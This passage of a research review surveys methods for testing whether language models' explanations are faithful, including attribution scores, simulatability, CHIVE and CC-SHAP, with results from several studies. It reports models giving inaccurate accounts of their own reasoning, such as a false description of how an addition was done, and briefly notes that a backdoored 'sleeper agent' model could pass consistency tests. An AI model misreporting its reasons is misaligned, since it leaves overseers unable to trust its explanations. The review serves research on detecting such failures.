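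Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners. Significantly more of them favored the BERTScore attributions than the log-probability ones as explanations of the summaries, a difference the automated evaluation hadn't shown. The researchers suggest that access to text alone may sometimes be good enough. The survey is weak evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, it measured how faithful the attributions seemed to people. *Noiser* (2025) adds limited noise to the input instead of deleting words. It has a language model rate whether the highlighted text is relevant to the output, and rightly calls this a measure of plausibility.

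### Successors that need fewer runs

Later work mostly tries to get similar scores with less computation:

| Method | Runs of the tested model for each new answer | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the original evaluation | Token probabilities |
| MExGen | Proportional to the number of text units | Text, or token probabilities if available |
| AT2 | At most one, after training | Attention weights |
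| Energy-based surrogate | None, after training | Text |

*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up tests that remove one source at a time. In one version, a smaller model discards the sources that seem unimportant, and the tested model scores only the rest. Using an even smaller model or keeping fewer sources saves time but makes the scores less accurate.

AT2 comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and some of them reflect what the model uses better than others do. AT2 learns from removal experiments on training examples how much to rely on each head:

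score of a source = Σ (learned coefficient of a head × that head's attention to the source)

The sum runs over all heads. For a new answer, AT2 needs only the attention weights. It performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every answer, and was several times more efficient. It can also attribute a final answer to parts of the model's earlier reasoning. But it requires access to the model's internals.

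Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use only text. They train a helper model to distinguish the tested model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. It gives each pair a number called its energy, which is low if prompt and response fit together. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that explain a chosen sentence of the response, by minimising:

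loss = energy(selected sentences, response sentence) − energy(remaining sentences, response sentence) + penalty for selecting many sentences

The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness, but the helper model calculates both. The tested model may never receive an edited prompt, because that part of the training is optional. Rezaee and colleagues therefore call their attributions observational, not causal. A document can fit an answer that the model took from memory, as with the correct citation for "Berlin". So I would use this method to find sentences worth testing, not to decide whether an explanation is faithful.

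### Checking an explanation against the scores

With attribution scores, a tester can check whether the parts of the input that an explanation cites are the ones with the largest measured effect. Suppose a model recommends radiation "because the tumour is small and has not spread", and the patient's notes have these invented scores:

| Sentence in the notes | Attribution score | Cited in the explanation? |
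|---|---|---|
| The tumour measures 2 cm. | 2.0 | yes |
| The scan shows no spread. | 0.2 | yes |
| The patient has refused surgery. | 1.8 | no |
| The patient is 61 years old. | 0.0 | no |

The cited sentences account for 2.2 of the total 4.0, or 55%. An explanation that cited all four sentences would reach 100%, so this share has the usual weakness of rewarding long explanations. The correlation between score and citation, which Matton and colleagues use for whole concepts, is only 0.11 here. The individual scores are more informative than either summary because they show that the explanation leaves out the refusal of surgery and cites a scan result that hardly mattered.

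This check requires matching the explanation to the input. The explanation calls the tumour "small", but the notes give its size in centimetres, so someone has to decide whether these refer to the same fact. A helper model can do this by splitting the explanation into atomic units (separately checkable pieces of information) and looking for each one in the input.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable this is in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. According to human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo split explanations into units correctly 96% of the time for news summaries but only 57% of the time for medical advice. The researchers also had it judge whether the units appeared in other texts. Its agreement with individual annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.71 for news and from 0.54 to 0.74 for medical advice, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.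 GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

A single error by the helper can make an explanation look much more faithful than it is. In the example, if the helper failed to match "has not spread" to the scan result, the correlation would rise from 0.11 to 0.64.

Conversely, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts attribution scores into words to compare them with reasons that models wrote themselves. It scores sentences with MExGen, then scores words only in the top-ranked sentence. If two essential facts were in different sentences, only one of them could get word-level scores.

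Some reasons in an explanation match nothing in the input. For example, an explanation may say that radiation works well on small tumours, which the model may have learned in training. Removing sentences from the notes can't test that reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models may ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training, for example by still predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. In that case, low scores for all the sources would be correct, and an explanation that credited one of them would be unfaithful.

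The scores are also only estimates. They depend on how the tester measures change, how many sources are removed at once, how well a linear formula fits and which sampled answer the tester wants to explain. Even an exact score would show only that a sentence affected the answer, not how. A patient's refusal of surgery might lead the model to recommend radiation because it rules out the main alternative, or because the word "refused" makes the model's recommendations more cautious for every treatment. An explanation could cite the right sentence and still misdescribe its role. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the attributions for the answer with those for the explanation, so they don't have to treat either set as the true reasons.

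When an explanation and the scores disagree, either could be wrong. To check, the tester can remove the disputed sentence, sample new answers and compare them with answers to a paraphrase of the input that changes about as much text. In the example, testing whether the patient's refusal of surgery changed the advice would take one edit and one paraphrase.

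## Can an explanation be tested by whether it predicts free-text outputs?

If a model recommends radiation "because the tumour is small and has not spread", a reader will expect the same advice for other patients with small tumours that have not spread. If the model's advice for those patients is different, the explanation has misled the reader. A tester can therefore show the explanation to an observer, ask the observer to predict the model's outputs on related inputs, and compare the predictions with the actual outputs. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer make these predictions.

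In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed this test for free-text explanations. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answers "no". The explanation is coherent, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

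### Precision and generality

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A helper model reads the explanation and writes related questions.
3. An observer reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to each related question. If the explanation doesn't imply an answer, the observer makes no prediction.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the tester compares its answers with the predictions.

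Two scores summarise the result:

precision = predictions that match the model's answer / all predictions made

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions for which the observer made a prediction

The toy recommender shows why both are useful. It puts X first whenever the history contains at least two of the four space films, which is true of 22 of the 32 possible histories. "Because you watched S1 and S2" implies that X will come first in the eight histories that contain both films. It does, so the precision is 1, but the explanation doesn't cover the other 14 histories in which X comes first. "Because you watched at least two space films" covers all 22 with the same precision. Its generality is also higher, because the 22 histories differ more from each other than the eight do.

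Observers may disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues told them to predict an answer only if it followed logically from the explanation, using common knowledge to fill gaps. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. But if the model believes that pigs are not omnivores, it can answer "no" consistently with its explanation, and the test will count the observer's prediction of "yes" as wrong. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long.

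They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks in which each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Precision was 77% to 84% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and 85% to 93% when the models had to pick the response people preferred. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than explanations written afterwards.

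In a control condition, the model had to justify the answer it had *not* chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the test can detect a very bad explanation, but an argument for the opposite answer is an easy case.

Precision had almost no correlation with human ratings of plausibility (0.012). The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.388, so disagreement between raters doesn't explain this.

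### Why Chen and colleagues left free text out

When a task has only two possible answers, an observer can easily check whether a prediction was right. A free-text task has many acceptable outputs, and an observer can't guess the model's exact wording. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model whose explanation for its summary is that named entities are important. The observer and the model could both fill their summaries of a new article with named entities, but the two texts would still differ.

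They suggest showing the observer the model's real output among several fakes and asking which one is real. The fakes would have to contradict the explanation, so in this example they would contain no named entities. This would turn free text back into multiple choice, but the result would depend heavily on the fakes. If a summary without named entities looks odd, an observer could reject it without reading the explanation.

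### Predicting a set of outputs

Limpijankit and colleagues ask the observer to narrow down the possible outputs instead of predicting one. For example, an observer who reads the explanation "the summary should include the key event" can expect a summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording.

They split the explanation into atomic units. For a new input *x*′, the observer's prediction is a set:

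predicted set = all outputs that contain every unit found in both the explanation and *x*′

The new input is usable only if it contains *every* unit of the explanation. For usable inputs, the score is:

precision = units of the explanation that appear in the model's output for *x*′ / all units of the explanation

Suppose an explanation mentions the key event, a quotation and the number of people affected, and a new article contains all three. If the model's summary leaves out only the quotation, precision is 2/3. Strictly, the prediction failed, because the summary is outside the predicted set, but the formula gives partial credit. An average precision of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean that 81% of the outputs were as predicted.

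Medical advice needs an extra step because a symptom in the patient's question won't necessarily appear in the model's answer. The helper model sorts the units into patient details and suggestions. The new question must contain all the patient details, and precision is the share of suggestions that appear in the new answer.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs, the explanations and three new inputs per explanation. It also split the explanations into units. Human annotators then checked which units appeared in the new inputs and outputs:

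| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, explanation written first | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation written afterwards | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, explanation written first | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, explanation written afterwards | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Usable new inputs | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |

The total of 76 may be an error, because the detailed breakdown lists 74 usable news articles and four unusable ones. Either way, nearly all the articles were usable, while more than 40% of the medical questions were not.

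The gap between the tasks remained with newer models. In a larger evaluation, where GPT-4 Turbo replaced the annotators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has since become old, reached a precision of 0.93 on news when it explained first, but 0.48 on medical advice.

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the models didn't follow their own explanations on the medical task. To support this, they gave the model its explanation when it wrote the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. This shows that the method can recognise an output that follows the explanation, but low precision can have causes other than a model not following its explanation.

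One problem is errors in the splitting. With medical explanations, GPT-4 Turbo's usual mistake was missing a detail. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when it was a suspected cause.

The new question may also contain something that justifies different advice. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a user has chest pain during exercise, and the model might suggest a gentler workout. If the user adds that they recently started taking a supplement high in caffeine, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The new question is usable because it keeps all the original details, so the changed advice lowers precision, even though the first explanation may have been faithful to the first answer.

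The formula can also miss an omission. In the radiation example, the explanation left out that the patient had refused surgery. If the new notes describe a patient who is willing to have surgery, the model may recommend surgery instead, and the low precision would reveal that something was missing. If the new notes also mention a refusal, the model will probably recommend radiation again, and the explanation will get a perfect score. The score therefore depends on details that the explanation left out and the helper may have included by chance.

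### What would the observer have predicted anyway?

A precision of 0.8 is weak evidence that the explanations are informative, because almost any summary of a news article will mention the key event, and an observer would expect this without reading an explanation. The instructions in this study probably made the problem worse, because the model was told to describe its approach in abstract terms and threatened with a heavy penalty for mentioning the article's topic or any of its details.

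Neither Limpijankit and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report results for observers who hadn't seen the explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues write that explanations help users "better predict" summaries, but their results can't show an improvement without this baseline. An easy control would be to take the units from the explanation of a *different* article and measure what share of them appear in the summary. If that share is also about 80%, the explanation contains little beyond what is true of summaries in general.

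Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used two language models, one weaker and one stronger, as judges to predict a model's answers on StrategyQA with and without its explanations. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 0.30 to 0.32 on average and the stronger judge's by 0.15 to 0.16. The stronger judge was already more accurate without them, so it had less to gain. Explanations also improved predictions in a smaller study with human observers.

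Part of the improvement may come from the judges guessing more often. The judges first decided whether they could infer an answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy was as low as 0.405 on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. If a judge answers more often after reading an explanation, its overall accuracy can rise even if its individual guesses are no better.

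The gain also varied with the type of related question. Hong and Roth compared questions written freely by language models with controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or a key term with a synonym. No type of question produced the largest gain in every setting. They also describe "anchoring," in which a judge repeats the model's original answer as its prediction. Such a judge will look accurate if the related questions rarely change the answer.

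### Simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* builds the baseline into the score:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points. The largest possible gain was 30 points, so the normalised gain is 30%. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

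The baseline solves the problem of the popular film that scores 1.0 for everyone. An observer who sees the film ranked first for one user will probably expect it to be first for the next. The explanation "because you watched the comedy" would have perfect precision, since the film also comes first for everyone else who watched the comedy. But the explanation would not improve the observer's prediction, so its gain would be about zero.

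The study covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of related questions. Each question describes a case in words, such as a patient's symptoms, and asks for one of two answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The two cases in a pair come from the same dataset and differ in at most two features. Five smaller or cheaper models made the predictions.

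Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gain was 11.0% to 36.5%, so even the best explanations gave less than half of the possible improvement. The normalised gain also varied by topic, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Some explanations are very misleading, which the average does not show. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car can go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

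Some prediction errors are unavoidable because the models' answers are partly random. A predictor that always gave Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the measured gain was 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Every output was one of two answers, which is the main limit here. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes the extension to free text as an open problem.

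### From free text to the frequency of a behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid predicting the text. Their system, CHIVE, asks how often a certain behaviour occurs in the model's responses and whether an edit to the prompt would change that frequency. It works in four stages:

1. **Sample.** The tested model writes 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
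2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. **Investigate.** An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses each time. Another model answers the fixed question for every response.
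4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually claimed that the range was 2 to 9. The agent tested several possible causes:

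| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment that explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| Show the function without the surrounding program | 93% |

Gemma apparently treated "max" and "min" as the limits of the range because of their names. The gradual change from "a" and "b" to "upper" and "lower" makes this explanation more convincing than the first edit alone would.

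Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that an observer can judge. Each claim describes the behaviour, its original frequency and an edit, and states that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they exclude claims where the change fell in between.

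This gap makes the labels less likely to result from chance. With 30 responses before and after an edit, the difference between the two frequencies has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a change of 15 points could easily be noise but one of 50 almost certainly isn't. However, the test doesn't cover moderate influences. It also misses some strong ones, because an edit that eliminates a behaviour found in 40% of responses changes its frequency by only 40 points.

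Excluding the cost of running the tested model, an investigation for the test set cost about $1.90 in Claude fees, and a shorter version for training data cost about $0.90. That is cheap enough for thousands of cases, but the selection is narrow. Filtering out vague causes, unreliable effects and edits that changed several things at once, then balancing true and false claims, left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

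### Better explanations for weak observers, worse for strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to measure the simulatability gain of explanations for free-text behaviour. They asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour. Five observer models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the claims with and without the explanation, and could read the original conversation in both conditions.

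The explanations did not help any of the observers. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on reports from earlier investigations, which list the causes of a behaviour together with the experiments that support them. The new explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and the claims were often wrong.

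Whether an explanation helps or hurts an observer's predictions depends on how well the observer can predict without it. An explanation that is right somewhat more often than not can help a weak observer that would otherwise be close to guessing. A strong observer can already infer a lot from the conversation, so the same explanation may lead it to replace a good judgement with a worse one.

The results probably differ from those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient profile has about ten features, and an explanation that names the two most important ones is useful for many other patients. CHIVE selects behaviour that surprised a capable model, and the cause may be a single phrase in a long conversation. CHIVE's cases are hard, so they don't show that explanations of ordinary free-text answers are useless.

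In the same study, training worked much better on a simpler task, answering "yes" or "no" to claims about the model's own behaviour. The trained models improved on new investigations and on planted cues, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on the new investigations. A model can thus learn to predict the effect of an edit someone else proposes without learning to name the right cause itself.

### Large gains on planted cues, small gains elsewhere

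Another way to improve explanations is to reward a model for reasoning that helps an observer predict its answers. Hase and Potts tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), using two kinds of related questions. Some were pairs of questions with and without a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion. Others were general questions written by a language model, for example with "most" changed to "least".

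A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the related question. If the prediction is wrong, the tested model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times until the simulator gets it right. For planted cues, the tested model is instructed to state openly that the cue influenced the answer. Training then makes successful reasoning more likely and misleading reasoning less likely. It gives extra weight to cases where seeing the reasoning, rather than only the answer, changed whether the simulator was right.

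With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose by 35 points on planted cues and by 2 points on general questions. Both figures come from the same dataset, but they use different scales. The 2 points are ordinary accuracy, while the 35 points are a measure called the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of real cue influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly recognised)

If a cue changes 20% of the answers and the simulator never detects it, accuracy is 80% but the G-mean is 0. When a model starts to mention cues, the G-mean can therefore rise much more than accuracy does. So the drop from 35 to 2 exaggerates the difference, although 2 points is a small gain on any scale. The G-mean also prevents a model from scoring well by attributing every answer to the cue, because the simulator would then predict none of the unchanged answers correctly.

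The improvement carried over to persuasive cues that were not in the training, but not to cues against an answer. This suggests the model learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than influences in general. Every answer in this study was a choice between two options, so even the 2 points are not evidence about free text.

### Does predictive value amount to faithfulness?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* assumes that a faithful explanation makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. Chen and colleagues similarly describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer is a person. This view is useful in practice because testers don't need to know the model's true reasons, and because explanations that repeat the whole input or fit every case get little or no credit.

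Prediction can also expose a plausible but false reason. CHIVE found that when Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, in all 30 responses. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. An observer who took this as the reason for the choice would expect the same choice in any order, but the model picked the show in only 4 of 30 responses when it was listed last.

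One objection is that the gain depends on the observer. The explanations that Hong and Roth tested improved a weaker judge's predictions about twice as much as a stronger judge's, and CHIVE's trained explanations helped some observers and misled others. Whether an explanation accurately reports what drove an output can't depend on who reads it. Similarly, Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but don't help any human predict it.

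Explanations from other models raise a further doubt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
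| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which the study takes as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, although those models had no access to the one they were explaining. Most of the gain may therefore come from sensible remarks about the task. The figures are also consistent with the view that models with similar training often use similar criteria, so another model's explanation may happen to be accurate.

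CHIVE found no sign of such self-knowledge. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data about that behaviour. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

Predictions can also fail to distinguish a true explanation from a false one. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which was false. An observer who believed this would still correctly predict Claude's answers to other sums, as long as Claude gets them right. An observer without any explanation would do equally well, so the true account and the false one would both have a gain of zero. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating explanations only as claims about behaviour that experiments can test, not as descriptions of the model's internal computation.

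An explanation that predicts a model's outputs is enough for someone who only wants to know what the model will do next, but not for someone who needs to know the cause. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcodes but explains its decisions by income. If people in richer areas nearly always have higher incomes, the explanation will predict most decisions about real applicants, and its gain may be high. Testing on related inputs taken from real data makes the mistake harder to notice, because those inputs preserve the link between postcode and income. To find it, the tester would have to change an applicant's postcode without changing the income, even if hardly any real applicant has that combination.

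## Do these tests detect unfaithfulness, or only inconsistency?

The unfaithfulness of the lender's explanation is hard to detect because nearly everything the explanation implies about real applicants is true. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs face this difficulty. Such tests check whether the model's answers and explanations fit together when something changes. Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency, and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

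Their reason is that answering and explaining may be separate processes. A language model learns from human text both how people answer questions and how they justify their answers. It could use different parameters for the two, and its justifications could agree with its answers on every input a tester tries without describing how it reached them. An extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. Its explanations would look consistent in every test that lacked the trigger.

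A pass is therefore provisional. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tester to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours before finding a flaw in the story. They also cite natural language inference, where models did well on sentence pairs for some time before researchers noticed that the models could often find the right label without the premise. The usual tests always supplied both sentences, so they couldn't expose this.

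Looking inside the model wouldn't immediately answer the question, because nobody has established how much the processes that produce the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful. A model could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself.

### CC-SHAP: comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a result among everything that contributed to it. For an input of *N* tokens, the contribution of token *j* to one output token is:

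φ(*j*) = (1/*N*) × Σ [val(*S* plus *j*) − val(*S*)] / C(*N* − 1, |*S*|)

Here val(*S*) is the probability of the output token when the model is given only the input tokens in the set *S*, and the sum runs over all sets that don't contain *j*. φ(*j*) is the average change in probability from adding token *j*, with each set size weighted equally. (The published formula lacks the factor 1/*N*, but that factor cancels in the next step.) Computing this exactly for 50 input tokens would require about a quadrillion sets, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample of roughly two sets per token.

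The next step turns the contributions into proportions:

*r*(*j*) = φ(*j*) / Σ |φ(*i*)|

In the toy recommender, each space film adds 0.2 to the score of X, whatever else is in the history. Each one therefore has a Shapley value of 0.2 and a proportion of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the comedy gets 0.

An explanation has many tokens, so the proportions are averaged over all of them. If *a*(*j*) is the proportion for the answer and *e*(*j*) the average proportion for the explanation, then:

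CC-SHAP = Σ *a*(*j*)*e*(*j*) / √[Σ *a*(*j*)² × Σ *e*(*j*)²]

The score is 1 if the two sets of proportions are identical, 0 if they have nothing in common, and negative if the tokens that support the answer mostly count against the explanation.

CC-SHAP also shows where the answer and the explanation differ, which a yes-or-no test does not. In a follow-up on three models that process both images and text, Parcalabescu and Frank found that the image mattered more for the explanation than for the answer.

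### High agreement doesn't make an explanation true

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. In an invented example of the difference, two models reject a loan application mainly because of the postcode, and both explain, "Your income is too low."

| Output | Postcode | Income | Debts | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, both models | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
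| Explanation by model A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Explanation by model B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

Model A bases its explanation on the stated income. Model B has learned that people in this postcode tend to be poor, so the postcode leads it both to reject the application and to write about low income. The explanation is equally misleading in both cases, but model B gets a perfect score because the calculation doesn't take the content of the explanation into account.

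A true explanation can also score badly. Suppose the toy recommender came with the remark "The comedy made no difference." The remark is true, but its score would be close to 0 because the comedy would largely determine its wording and has no effect on the ranking. Faithfulness therefore does not strictly require similar contributions, although Parcalabescu and Frank argue that it does.

They also see CC-SHAP as a step closer to the model's inner workings. The step is small, because calculating Shapley values means hiding many sets of input tokens and recording how the model's output probabilities change. This is input editing on a larger scale, and it doesn't require the model's weights.

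When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests three times on 100 ComVE examples with seven models, CC-SHAP was far more stable than the older tests. They attribute this to the input contributions, which stay almost the same even when the model words its explanation differently. This stability is convenient, but it is also a reason to doubt the measure. If the explanation cites the applicant's income in one run and the debts in the next, a measure of faithfulness should be able to distinguish the two.

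### The tests disagree with each other

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and seven older tests on 11 open models that are now old, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. Five of the older tests apply to reasoning written before the answer. One is the planted-cue test, and the other four corrupt the reasoning. Three of these four cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots or add a mistake, and the reasoning passes if the answer changes. The fourth paraphrases the reasoning, which passes if the answer stays the same.

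These are some of the results on e-SNLI. The figures for the older tests are the share of explanations that passed:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | Mistral 7B, chat version | GPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65% | 52% | 60% | 58% |
| Planted cue | 1% | 38% | 47% | 100% |
| Reasoning cut short | 53% | 27% | 32% | 0% |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57% | 27% | 38% | 0% |
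| Mistake added to reasoning | 58% | 18% | 26% | 0% |
| Reasoning paraphrased | 47% | 71% | 59% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before answer | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Llama 2 7B looks almost entirely unfaithful on some tests and fairly faithful on others. Parcalabescu and Frank report that chat versions generally score higher than base versions. For Llama 2 7B, this is true on CC-SHAP, planted cues and paraphrasing, but the base version scores higher on the other four tests. Parcalabescu and Frank found no relation between self-consistency and model size, whereas Siegel and colleagues later found that larger models did better within each family.

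Parcalabescu and Frank present the disagreement as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. It shows that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, but one of them could still measure faithfulness. We should also expect some disagreement, because counterfactual edits test explanations written after the answer, while the four corruption tests check whether the answer depends on reasoning written before it. Both Llama models in the table also did poorly on this task. They were right 23% and 21% of the time when they answered directly, and 32% and 38% when they reasoned first, compared with 33% for random guessing. The models may therefore have been guessing many of the answers they explained.

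Of the older tests, counterfactual edits agreed best with CC-SHAP. Parcalabescu and Frank see it as an advantage that CC-SHAP scores GPT2 more moderately than the older tests do. But a model may be guessing and still get a high CC-SHAP score. On ComVE, GPT2 did no better than chance, yet its CC-SHAP score for reasoning before the answer was 0.35, the highest of all 11 models.

### Testing the tests on edited models

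Comparing tests can't show which one is right unless we know which explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, try to establish this by changing the facts stored in a model.

One of their questions is "Is Rihanna a singer?" They edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" should be a more faithful explanation than "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer". They then apply a faithfulness test to both explanations and check which scores higher.

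The quality of the test, which Zaman and Srivastava call its causal diagnosticity, is an average over all such pairs:

diagnosticity = (pairs where the better explanation scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Random scores would give 0.5. There are four tasks:

- **FactCheck** consists of yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** asks, for example, which country relates to Paris as Greece does to Athens. One copy of the model learns that Lyon is the capital of France, so it should rely on Paris being a French city and not on its being the capital.
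- **Object counting** asks how many items on a list are, say, fruit. The edits swap the categories of some items in a way that leaves the total the same.
- **Multi-hop reasoning** requires several facts. One question asks whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, who has seven. One copy believes that Baldwin has three and the other that he has four.

These are the results for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order:

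| Test | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |
| Reasoning cut short | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
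| Mistake added to reasoning | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Reasoning paraphrased | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before answer | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots did best overall and was the only test to score significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. CC-SHAP was close to chance on FactCheck and object counting.

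Simulatability, measured here as the gain in a small helper model's accuracy from reading the explanation, scored about 0.5 everywhere. This is little evidence for or against predictive value as a standard, because both explanations in a pair imply the same answer. A helper that reads either one should predict that the model will deny that Rihanna is a singer. A related question, such as whether Rihanna works in law, could have distinguished the two explanations.

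The counterfactual edit test has no score because it needs the model to write a new explanation after each edit, and here the explanations are fixed in advance. In an earlier preprint, Zaman and Srivastava scored the test 0.000 on every task, under a rule that gave no credit for ties. They dropped these figures from the final version and explained that their framework can't assess this kind of test, so the zeros are not evidence against it.

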